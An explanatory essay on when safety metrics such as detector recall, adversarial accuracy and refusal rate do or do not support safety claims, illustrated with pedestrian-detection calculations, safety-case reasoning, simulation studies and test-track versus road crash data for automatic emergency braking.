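# When a safety metric stops supporting the claim it was attached to

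## Metrics, safety claims and the reasoning between them

A safety metric is a number computed by a fixed procedure from tests or records of a system and cited as evidence that the system is safe. Developers and regulators rely on such numbers because the outcome they care about, people getting hurt, is usually rare and slow to observe. An accurate number can still give no support to the claim it accompanies. Whether it supports the claim depends on reasoning that usually goes unwritten.

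In an invented example, a manufacturer runs a car's pedestrian detector on street photographs in which human labellers have marked 2,000 pedestrians. The detector finds 1,900 of them, or 95%, and the manufacturer concludes that the car is safe around pedestrians. The 95% is the metric, and the manufacturer's conclusion is the claim. The claim is about whether the whole car will injure people, on every road and in every season, while the metric measures only how often one component detects pedestrians in a set of photographs. The link is whatever reasoning would justify drawing the claim from the metric, and the manufacturer has written none of it down.

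In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin drew this distinction for arguments in general. He called the facts a speaker appeals to the data, the conclusion the claim, and the general rule that licenses the step between them the warrant. In his example, Harry was born in Bermuda (data), so Harry is a British subject (claim), since a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject (warrant). If a challenger asks "What have you got to go on?", more data may settle the matter. More data will not help if the challenger asks "How do you get there?", because the same question arises about the new data. A manufacturer who tests on another 20,000 pedestrians therefore has more data, but still has not justified the step from that data to its claim.

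Toulmin also noticed that people appeal to data openly but to warrants only implicitly, so the link is easy to lose. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the remaining parts of the scheme. A qualifier marks how strongly the conclusion follows (Harry is *presumably* British). Backing is the reason to believe the warrant, in Harry's case the nationality statutes. A rebuttal is a circumstance that would set the warrant aside, such as Harry's parents both being aliens. For the car, backing might be collision records showing that cars with better detectors hit fewer people. If the photographer worked only by day, darkness would be a rebuttal. Safety engineers call such doubts defeaters and write them into their arguments.

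### Three metrics

Recall, adversarial accuracy and refusal rate turn up again and again in arguments about the safety of machine-learning systems. Recall is the share of the objects really present that a detector finds. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) gives the standard formula, in which true positives are objects found and false negatives are objects missed:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false negatives}}$$

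The detector finds 1,900 pedestrians and misses 100.
Recall = 1,900 / (1,900 + 100) = 95%.

Recall gives every missed object the same weight, whatever the consequences of missing it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene in which a detector found five of nine objects and raised no false alarms, for a recall of 55.6%. One of the four missed objects was a cyclist whom a collision would probably have killed, and the paper's own severity-weighted score for the scene is zero.

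Adversarial accuracy concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and attacks, which are deliberate changes to an input meant to make the classifier err. It is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a given set of attacks has altered them. Testers cap the size of the change. In the notation of *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026), a model *f* is robust at an input *x* with true label *y* if *f*(*x′*) = *y* for every *x′* within a distance ε of *x*. The metric itself is a simple fraction:

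$$\text{adversarial accuracy} = \frac{\text{inputs classified correctly after the attack}}{\text{all inputs tested}}$$

A model classifies 940 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack then changes its answer on 300 of those 940. The model still classifies 640 of the 1,000 images correctly, so its adversarial accuracy is 64%.

Papers often report an attack success rate instead, which has a different denominator. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) counts only the inputs that the model originally got right, which in the example gives 300 / 940, or about 32%, so the two figures do not add up to 100%. Robustness is also defined over every permitted change, while a test covers only the attacks someone ran. A stronger attack might break more inputs, so measured robustness is an upper bound on true robustness, as *Solving adversarial examples requires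 solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out.

Refusal rate is the share of a set of test prompts that a language model declines to answer:

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{\text{prompts the model declines}}{\text{all prompts in the set}}$$

A model declines 170 of 200 harmful prompts.
Refusal rate = 170 / 200 = 85%.

A model's refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) identifies refusals by searching responses for stock phrases such as "As a language model". The choice of prompts matters as much. A model that declined everything would score 100%, so *DUAL-Bench* (2025) computes the rate separately for harmful and benign requests.

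Some of the other 15% may be harmless, because a model can respond to a bad request without giving anything harmful away. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) labels such responses separately, as safe compliance. The share of requests a model doesn't refuse can be much larger than the share that succeed in getting something harmful. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), the model GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of harmful requests on average, and 2.7% of the attempts succeeded. DrugAgent, a science agent built on the same model, refused only 8.7%, yet just 1.3% of attempts succeeded.

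### Harm, risk and the safety case

The usual starting point for definitions is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and how severe it is. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines risk in almost the same words. The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product still carries some risk. It warns that the public tends to understand "safe" as protection from every hazard.

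None of the three metrics measures risk in this sense. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the probability of harm depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. Suppose a fleet of the invented cars encounters a pedestrian in its path 40,000 times a year and the detectors miss 5% of them, or 2,000 a year. With the same 95% recall, the fleet hits 200 people a year if one miss in ten ends in a collision, but only one person every five years if one miss in ten thousand does.

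A threshold separates acceptable values from unacceptable ones. People set thresholds both on metrics ("recall of at least 95%") and on risk ("fewer than one death per so many kilometres"). Meeting a metric threshold shows that a system meets a risk threshold only if someone has worked out how the two correspond. A safety performance indicator ties a metric and its threshold to one stated claim, to keep that correspondence explicit.

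Engineers are supposed to work it out in a document called a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one stated use in one stated setting. The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other British industries followed after accidents of their own. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to argue that it has met that goal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the contents into claims, arguments and evidence. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, so it is what Toulmin called a warrant. An argument can be written down and still be unsound. Habli and colleagues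 concede that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool, and that without the right mindset they can become mere paperwork.

### Five premises

For the 95% to support "the car is safe around pedestrians", five things have to be true.

1. **The count is correct.** The 1,900 finds are real finds, and the labellers marked everyone who was there. If this fails, the number itself is wrong: the labellers overlooked people half hidden behind parked vans, say, and the detector's failure to find them never entered the total.
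2. **The metric reflects the property it names.** Here the property is the ability to detect pedestrians. If this fails, the score is high for some other reason, perhaps because the detector has learned to look for zebra crossings and most people in the photographs are standing on one.
3. **The test resembles use.** If this fails, the detector does well on clear daytime photographs and badly on a wet road at night.
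4. **The property governs harm.** If this fails, detection improves and the number of injured people does not, because the car sees the pedestrian and brakes too late.
5. **All of this still holds after changes.** If this fails, a software update or a new camera has made the result out of date, while the 95% stays in the brochure.

The argument for the claim needs all five premises, so small doubts about each add up. A reviewer who is 90% confident of each premise, and who treats the doubts as independent, should be about 59% confident that all five hold (0.9^5). If the doubts may be related, the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. If a premise fails, the car may well still be safe around pedestrians, but the manufacturer has not given a reason to think so.

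Measurement theorists have names for parts of this chain. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) ask whether an output measures what people take it to mean (construct validity), whether the study supports the relationship it asserts within its own setting (internal validity), and whether the result carries over to the people, times and places of actual use (external validity). They also explain that premise 2 can fail unnoticed when developers split one dataset at random into training and test portions, because the same misleading cue can end up in both. Premise 4 doesn't fit neatly into these three categories, and Mukundan and colleagues treat it as a further claim about a decision policy, because a score can predict outcomes accurately even if using it doesn't improve them.

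### Never held, held for less, or broke later

People use the phrase "turned out not to mean safety" for very different failures of a metric. In some cases, the metric never supported the safety claim. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined 160 prompts that another research group had written to test whether language models break their providers' usage policies. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies, on any reasonable reading, allow a model to give. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one was clearly against OpenAI's policy to answer, while seven were borderline and two were plainly fine. The earlier group had nonetheless taken a success rate above 80% in that category as a sign that the policy was failing. This error overstated the risk, but the same kind of error could as easily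 overstate safety, since a model that refused all 160 prompts would get a perfect refusal rate partly by refusing requests that the policies allow.

In other cases, the metric supports a narrower claim than the one that was made. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. A 2016 evaluation compared the software's output with ophthalmologists' readings and found high sensitivity (the medical word for recall) and high specificity. Because the disease is visible in the retina, there is a sound clinical reason to trust the result for spotting cases that need referral in photographs of that kind. The result does not yet support using the software to guide referrals or treatment in a particular clinic, where the patients and image quality may differ. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a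 guide for policymakers, suggests checking for this overreach by asking what the developer claims, what the developer tested, and whether the two match.

The link between a metric and a claim can also hold at first and fail later. In another of Toulmin's examples, retold by Verheij, someone has checked that all of Jack's sisters have red hair, and Anne is one of them, so presumably Anne has red hair. The warrant was good on the day of the check, but Anne may since have dyed her hair or gone grey. AI products are especially exposed to this problem because many run on another company's language model, which, Lee and colleagues observe, the supplier may update outside the product owner's control. The AI Act's term for part of this problem is "substantial modification", which means a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance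 or alters its intended purpose.

Each of these problems has a different remedy. If the metric never supported the claim, the developer needs a different metric. If the claim was overstated, the developer can keep the metric but needs to narrow the wording or add evidence from the wider setting. If the metric once supported the claim but no longer does, the developer needs a new test and a way to notice sooner if this happens again.

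### Ranking two systems and claiming a limit

The form of a safety claim also affects how much the reasoning from metric to claim must establish. "Detector B is safer than detector A" requires less than "the risk from detector B is below the tolerable limit", because errors that affect both detectors equally cancel out in the comparison.

Attack success rates show how this works. A human or automated judge decides whether each attack succeeded, and judges make mistakes. Let *a* be the true share of successful attacks, *T* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *F* the share of failures that the judge mistakes for successes. In the analysis by Chouldechova and colleagues the expected score is then

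$$T a + F(1-a) = F + (T-F)\,a$$

As long as *T* is larger than *F* and the judge treats both systems alike, the system with the higher true rate also gets the higher expected score. The expected scores therefore rank the systems correctly, but they can be far from the true rates. With *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.3, a system that yields to 5% of attacks scores 33% on average, so its score can't be used to check whether it meets a limit on risk.

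Ranking is easier, then, but it still requires the judge to err at the same rates on both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems on which exactly half of all attacks succeed, scored by a judge who is right 80% of the time on both. One scores 0.60 and the other 0.46, only because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each. (Values of 0.9 and 0.3 for *T* and *F* on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second, produce those scores.) The two scores being compared must also estimate the same quantity. In one published comparison of attack methods, the winner scored 0.89 and the other method 0.31, but the winner had 392 tries at each prompt and the other was scored on one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

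A ranking of models also holds only within a certain scope. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second, because the second estimate has to allow for chance in which questions the benchmark's makers picked.

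Comparative claims are common in AI safety cases partly because absolute ones are hard to support. Lee and colleagues note that developers often argue that a system is "no worse than baseline", where the baseline is a human or an older system that nobody formally certified. If the baseline is a human driver, the comparison doesn't establish a limit on risk unless someone also gives that driver's rate of hitting pedestrians and argues that it is tolerable.

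## How pedestrian-detection recall relates to avoiding collisions

Recall measures only the detector, but avoiding a collision depends on the whole car, including a tracker that links detections over time, a planner that decides whether to brake, and the brakes. Using recall as evidence about collisions therefore relies on the fourth premise, that the measured property governs harm. The premise can fail even with perfect brakes, because two detectors with the same recall can have very different patterns of misses.

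Suppose 1,000 pedestrians each appear in 10 frames (single camera images) as a car approaches them. Detector A misses the pedestrian in a random 10% of the frames. Detector B detects 900 of the pedestrians in every frame and never detects the other 100.

Recall of A = 9,000 / 10,000 = 90%.
Recall of B = (900 × 10) / 10,000 = 90%.

The chance that A misses a given pedestrian in all ten frames is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, so A almost certainly detects all 1,000 people at least once. B misses 100 of them in every frame. If the car brakes only for people detected in at least six of the ten frames, it fails to brake for about 1.6 of the 1,000 people with A and 100 with B.

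Real detectors fall in between. Some misses are close to random, but a dark coat or an unusual posture that hides a person in one frame will usually hide the same person a tenth of a second later. A tester can distinguish A from B by counting misses per person instead of per frame, if the labels track each person across frames.

### Distance, timing and box position

Recall also ignores how far away the missed objects are. *Risk Ranked Recall* gives the example of an image with four vehicles, two of them distant. A detector that finds any two of the four has a recall of 50%, although missing the two distant ones poses little or no risk at that moment. The paper proposes sorting objects by collision risk, separating imminent risks from potential ones, and computing recall for each group.

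The timing of missed detections matters because the car keeps moving. At 40 km/h and ten frames per second, it travels 1.1 metres per frame. Ten missed frames in a row at the start of a short approach therefore use up 11 metres of braking distance, while ten scattered over a long approach may be harmless.

The position of the box that the detector draws around each person also matters. Testers usually count a detection as correct if this box overlaps the human-drawn label enough. They usually measure overlap by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) shows that a box with a higher overlap can be less safe. Take a label 100 pixels wide and 200 high. A predicted box that covers only the left 60% of the label has an overlap of 0.60. A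 box of 200 by 220 pixels that contains the whole label has an overlap of 20,000 / 44,000, or 0.45. With a pass mark of 0.5, the first counts as a hit and the second as a miss. But if the planner treats everything outside the box as free road, the car may hit the part of the person outside the first box, while the second box keeps it clear of the whole person.

Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe only if the box contains the entire label, and propose enlarging every predicted box by the largest factor that any training image required. When they tried to prove with a theorem prover that the enlarged boxes would always cover the pedestrian, the proof failed until they added a premise missing from their written argument, that the human-drawn labels enclose the pedestrians. This premise belongs to the first of the five premises, that the count is correct. The proof also assumes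 that the detector behaves on the road exactly as it did on the training images, which they describe as an extremely strong condition. Enlarging boxes also doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely.

### Test results beside safety claims

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, pairs typical test results with examples of claims that a safety case might draw from them. It describes these claims as rather speculative and uses them to show how far the usual metrics are from the ones a safety case needs. The first two columns below come from its tables, and the third gives an assumption made in going from each result to the claim.

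| Test result | Claim in the safety case | What the step takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of 0.87 on traffic-light images | The detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images | The test images represent the places where the car will drive |
| A tracker followed 41% of pedestrians and lost 19% over 20 frames | The system identifies 80% of pedestrians visible for at least a second | Partial tracking is good enough, and a second is soon enough at the car's speed |
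| The system detected every red light in the test within 1.6 seconds, at 80 metres or more | The system detects all red lights from beyond the stopping distance | The car can always stop within 80 metres |
| Two detectors on different cameras each have recall of 0.85 | Both miss the same vehicle 2% of the time | The two detectors fail independently (0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.02) |

None of these claims is about collisions. Bloomfield and colleagues do include a collision claim, a limit of 89 crashes per million miles, but they base it on road records, not detector scores. They list "Metrics fail to adequately measure safety" among the possible defeaters of a safety case and advise developers to justify the link between metrics and safety, but they do not show how to do this for a detector. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out that the templates contain a claim about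 crashes and a claim about recognising traffic lights, but no argument for how the second affects the first.

### From a hazard to a limit on missed frames

Salay and colleagues fill the gap between the safety case for the whole car and the test results for its detector with an argument they call an integration safety case. In their worked example, a laser-based detector has to find a stopped car ahead.

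1. **Start from a hazard.** The hazard analysis for the whole vehicle identifies a dangerous situation: the vehicle is approaching a stopped car and will hit it unless it brakes. Anything that interrupts braking for long enough can cause a crash.
2. **Find out how long is long enough.** Physics and simulation give the worst case at the 40 km/h speed limit. It is an interruption of 0.48 seconds that begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car, with the vehicle accelerating in the meantime. At ten frames a second, that is five frames.
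3. **Allow for the rest of the software.** The tracker remembers a car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. A dangerous interruption therefore takes at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames.
4. **Turn the count into a probability.** The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the detector misses the car in each frame with probability *p*, independently of the other frames, the chance of at least 14 misses is

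$$\sum_{k=14}^{55}\binom{55}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{55-k}$$

5. **Measure *p* on the frames that matter.** These are the frames with a car directly ahead, and misses of other objects do not count. In a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. With a 99% margin for sampling error, the figures become 6.7% and 11.0%.
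6. **Combine the results.** At those rates, a dangerous run of misses happens in at most 1 in 87,000 ordinary approaches and 1 in 485 crowded ones. Weighted by how common crowded scenes are, the overall limit is about 1 in 10,000. The example assumes one such approach every 500 metres and a crash after every dangerous run, which gives a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

A developer can also use the same formulas in reverse, starting from a tolerable crash probability and solving for the largest acceptable *p*. The detector team can then test against that limit. It applies to misses of the car directly ahead in stated conditions, not to overall recall, and it depends on this vehicle's brakes and tracker.

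The final figure is a probability per tenth of a second, so even a small value can mean frequent crashes. One dangerous run per 10,000 approaches, with an approach every 500 metres, means a crash every 5,000 kilometres. Bloomfield and colleagues put conventional vehicles in the United States at about two crashes per million miles, or one every 800,000 kilometres. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, so the true rate could be far lower, but the example demonstrates a method and does not show that this detector is good enough. It does show that more testing would help in crowded scenes, which account for 89% of the total. Their contribution is large because a sample of 67 frames needs a wide margin for error, even though the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower there.

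Salay and colleagues assume that every other component works as designed, that the position and speed reported for a detected car are correct, and that the vehicle drives in clear summer daylight. They also assume that each miss is independent of the last. This assumption worries me most, and readers could overlook it because it is implicit in the formula.

Salay and colleagues concede that this fails for unusual-looking cars, where a miss in one frame makes misses in the next frames likely. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 is of a kind the detector never recognises. Those cars add only 0.1 percentage points to the frame miss rate, but they alone cause a dangerous run in 1 of every 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated limit. This is detector B's problem on a smaller scale. Pedestrians would also need a separate scenario, since a person can step into the road with far fewer than 55 frames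 of warning.

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) uses a similar derivation to set a requirement for recall itself, for an aircraft taxiing towards a "no entry" sign. The safety target allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six of them. If misses are independent, the system can meet the target with a miss rate of up to 12.4% per image, but Pai requires a slightly stricter recall of at least 0.9. At a recall of 0.9, the system would fail to confirm a sign about once in 20,000 operations.

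A 90% recall requirement can have a reason behind it, but that reason applies to only one system. The required recall would be about 0.82 if the software had to detect the sign in five images, and about 0.91 if in seven. The target is also fairly lenient because the pilots are still the main protection and the system only warns them.

A detector that behaved like B would meet the recall requirement and miss one sign in ten, 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent. He defends assuming independence to set the requirements, but says developers must then verify them on realistic, correlated images. The requirements include the target for whole taxi operations, so B would fail at that stage. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2 in 10,000, a developer needs about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

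### Average precision and simulated collisions

Another way to examine the link is to put different detectors into the same car and count collisions. This requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it meets next. For example, a car that brakes late is closer to the pedestrian in the following frame. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, ran such a test in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained detectors of eight designs and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours, producing 16 detectors. They tested each one on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic, with the rest of the driving software unchanged.

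They compared the number of collisions with several detection metrics. The standard one is average precision, which combines recall with precision (the share of detections that are real) over a range of confidence thresholds. They also tried "planner-centred" metrics, which measure how far the planned path moves when the planner receives the detector's output instead of perfect information. The table shows how strongly each metric correlates with collisions, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

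| Metric | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, weighted towards nearby objects | 0.955 |
| nuScenes Detection Score (average precision plus errors in position, size, heading and speed) | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.903 |
| Planner-centred: average shift of the path | 0.770 |
| Planner-centred: shift of the path's end point | 0.653 |

This is good evidence that the link can hold. Cars with better detectors crashed less, and a metric that takes four minutes to compute predicted much of the result of a three-day simulation. The planner-centred metrics did worse, which is surprising because they were designed to reflect what matters for driving. They may have done worse because they give the same score whether a path shifts a metre towards a pedestrian or a metre away. The estimates are rough, though, because there were only 16 detectors. If the results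 were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 0.74 to 0.97 for average precision and 0.44 to 0.92 for the average path shift.

The study supports using average precision to rank detectors, but it does not support a claim that any of them is safe enough. One reason is that the correlation would be exactly the same if every detector had caused ten times as many collisions.

The ranking has limits too. Schreier and colleagues used a single planner, and note that other planners might rely on different cues. They included half-trained detectors, which widened the spread in quality and so tends to raise a correlation, whereas a manufacturer usually has to choose between fully trained detectors of similar quality. The metrics cover all traffic participants together, so a detector could do well on cars and badly on pedestrians without this showing in the correlation. Schreier and colleagues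 also computed the metrics from the same simulated drives in which they counted the collisions, so the test conditions matched the driving conditions by design. A score from a separate set of photographs might predict collisions less well.

### Scores for planned paths

Researchers face the same question when they test a planner on recorded traffic. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects other teams' published results for driving systems on two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a planned four-second path against recorded traffic, which does not react to the car. Bench2Drive has the system drive 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other road users do react. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction.

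An older metric, the distance between the planned path and a human driver's path, did not predict the driving score. The rank correlation was −0.36 over seven systems. A negative correlation is expected, since a larger error should mean worse driving, but one this weak could easily be chance. NAVSIM's aggregate score, which combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and time to collision, predicted it much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over eight systems.

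NAVSIM's collision score had a correlation of only 0.45 with driving score, well below the 0.83 for progress along the route. The eight systems all scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which left little variation to correlate with driving score. The low correlation therefore does not show that avoiding collisions on recorded traffic is a poor predictor of avoiding them in a reactive simulation. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth on driving score, and without it the correlation for the remaining seven systems rises to about 0.67.

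More importantly, the driving score is itself a proxy for good driving rather than a count of collisions. It rewards completing the route as well as not hitting anyone. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, so a car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that drives half the route without incident and stops.

Some versions of the score also penalise driving too slowly, multiplying the score by 0.7. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's low rank to these penalties, but they also say that the protocol used to compare the eight systems reports slow driving separately, as an efficiency figure. SafeDrive may instead have lost points on unfinished routes, but the published scores do not show whether it did.

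### Weighting errors by their consequences

Recall counts every miss equally, so an obvious remedy is to give dangerous misses more weight. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* multiplies a detector's score by 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 or 0, depending on how badly a collision with the missed object would injure someone. The paper sets these weights by judgement, so the resulting score is not an estimate of harm.

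Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use a physical quantity instead. For each missed object, they compute how hard the car would have had to brake to avoid it, and record the highest value reached while the detector was missing it. If the object moves at a steady speed, the required deceleration is

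$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t)}$$

where Δ*v* is the speed at which the car is closing in, *R* the distance to the object and *t* the car's reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. For a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 10 m/s, a miss at 30 metres calls for braking at 1.9 m/s², which is comfortable. At 13 metres it calls for 5.0 m/s², above the 4.0 at which Kaul and colleagues start to call a miss critical.

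They applied this metric and two related ones, for false alarms and steering, to three detection systems on two collections of recorded drives. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds, which supports the complaint that raw error counts include many harmless mistakes.

However, the metric does not reliably identify dangerous misses. Before scoring a miss, it checks whether the car and the object could collide, but this check ignores lanes and road layout. In one of the two collections, about 90% of the supposedly critical misses of other cars involved vehicles outside the car's path. A stricter check reduced the number of critical misses there from 2,946 to 47. Ranking the three systems by total braking demand from misses also gives the same order as ranking them by plain recall, for cars and for trucks in both collections.

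Nobody has yet checked this metric against collisions. The detectors never controlled the cars in the recordings, so there were no collisions to compare it with, and Kaul and colleagues say that it cannot replace closed-loop testing. They recommend it for finding failures to examine more closely. The metric can be applied to any kind of object, but they evaluated it only on cars and trucks, not on pedestrians. Schreier and colleagues did check a simpler weighting, which just favours nearby objects, and found that it raised the correlation with simulated collisions from 0.903 to 0.955.

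Collisions are hard to use as a check because they can be rare even in simulation. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tests a method that chooses where in the image to run a detector based on which hypothetical objects would change the car's plan. In 465 simulated runs, the car had two preventable collisions with this method, compared with five to eight with each of four alternatives. If two methods were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as two to eight would still occur by chance about one time in nine. The paper finds a clearer difference in how often the car failed to brake when it should have, and says that the experiment "characterizes braking behavior, not driving safety".

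## Whether test-track results hold on the road

Simulations can show which detector leads to fewer simulated collisions. A claim about real streets also depends on the third premise, that the test result holds in actual use. Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is a good case because researchers have both tested these systems on tracks and counted the crashes of cars with and without them. The system monitors the road while a person drives, warns of a likely collision with a pedestrian, and brakes if the driver doesn't.

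The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, has rated pedestrian crash avoidance systems since 2019 by driving cars towards mannequins in daylight at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). The mannequins represent an adult crossing the road, a child crossing from behind parked cars, or an adult standing in the lane facing away. Nearly half of the systems tested on 2021 models earned the top rating, "superior" (IIHS, *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes*, 2022).

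### Crash rates with and without the system

Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, examined whether these systems prevent crashes on the road. She chose models from 2017 to 2020 on which the system was optional, to compare otherwise similar cars, and found 1,483 pedestrian crashes in police records from 18 states. Cars with the system had 24.0 of these crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years (one car insured for one year), against 41.6 for cars without it. That rate is 42% lower, but the two groups also differed in models, drivers and states. After she adjusted for these differences, the reduction was 27% (95% interval 14% to 38%).

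Insurance records do not show how much of a car's driving happens in the dark or on fast roads. To compare crash risk in those conditions, Cicchino estimated exposure from crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which pedestrian braking should not affect. If cars without the system had 20 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 of these rear-end hits, and cars with it had 15, the odds that a crash involved a pedestrian would be 25% lower with the system. She found the same reduction in the real data.

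In their *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims, asked the US government to require pedestrian braking that works in the dark. The petition includes her full results.

| Condition | Change in odds of a pedestrian crash | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | −32% | −49% to −9% |
| Dawn, dusk, or dark with street lighting | −33% | −56% to +1% |
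| Dark without street lighting | +32% | −25% to +133% |
| Speed limit 25 mph or less | −32% | −55% to +2% |
| Speed limit 30–35 mph | −34% | −54% to −5% |
| Speed limit 40–45 mph | −22% | −45% to +19% |
| Speed limit 50 mph or more | +32% | −30% to +150% |
| Car not turning | −34% | −49% to −13% |
| Car turning | +10% | −29% to +68% |

The positive figures do not show that the system causes crashes. Only about 70 of the 646 crashes happened on unlit roads in the dark, so the interval there ranges from a useful reduction in crashes to a large increase. However, the differences between unlit roads and daylight, and between turning and not turning, are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for an effect of speed is weaker.

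Unlit roads account for 14% of US pedestrian crashes but 36% of fatal ones, according to the 2020 figures in the petition. The next table applies these shares to 1,000 pedestrian crashes and 1,000 fatal ones, assuming the system prevents 32% of crashes in lit conditions and none on dark, unlit roads.

| | Lit conditions | Dark and unlit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crashes without the system | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |
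| Prevented by the system | 275 | 0 | 275 (28%) |
| Fatal pedestrian crashes without the system | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |
| Prevented by the system | 205 | 0 | 205 (21%) |

A system can therefore prevent more than a quarter of all pedestrian crashes and still do nothing in the conditions where over a third of the fatal ones happen. Even the 21% estimate is optimistic, because it depends on the system working as well against fatal crashes as against minor ones. For serious and fatal crashes together, Cicchino's two methods gave reductions of 21% and 3%, and neither could rule out no effect.

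The reduction in pedestrian crashes rose to between 45% and 49% when the analysis excluded crashes on unlit roads, at speed limits of 50 mph or more and during turns. A claim limited to the remaining conditions would be stronger than the general one and better supported. The daytime ratings came from similarly narrow conditions, since none of the three scenarios involved darkness, a turning car or a speed near 50 mph.

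### Testing at night

IIHS then repeated its daytime test in full darkness with eight small SUVs. For seven of them, performance generally fell enough to lower a superior rating to "advanced", the next one down, with high beams and to "basic" with low beams. The eighth, a Volkswagen that relied only on radar, did about as well as it had by day, when it was the worst performer. IIHS introduced official night ratings later that year, and only four of the first 23 vehicles earned a superior rating (IIHS, *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 2022).

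Systems have improved since then. The motoring organisation AAA tested pedestrian braking at night in 2019, when no car avoided the mannequin, and again in 2025, when cars avoided it in 60% of runs. AASHTO Journal, which covers US state transport departments, took this to mean that the technology "is significantly reducing crashes between vehicles and pedestrians at night". The test can't establish that, because it covered only four cars, according to ConsumerAffairs, and they were driven at 25 mph towards an adult mannequin crossing a closed course (Carrier Management, 2025). The result is good evidence that some newer cars can stop for a pedestrian in the dark at that speed, but weak evidence of how they would perform on unlit roads with faster traffic.

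The pedestrian's clothing matters too. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three SUVs at 40 km/h towards a mannequin on a crosswalk at night. They varied the street lighting and dressed the mannequin in black, in white, in a reflective running jacket over black clothing, or in black with reflective strips at the joints, which help human drivers recognise a moving person.

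The Honda CR-V never slowed for the mannequin in the reflective jacket or the strips, although it did slow for the mannequin in plain black when there was street lighting. The Mazda CX-5 slowed for the jacket but never for the strips. The Subaru Forester avoided the mannequin in all but one of its 53 runs. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the strips as separate pieces instead of a whole person. They did not test the fluorescent clothing that road workers wear, but AAA did, and its results ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

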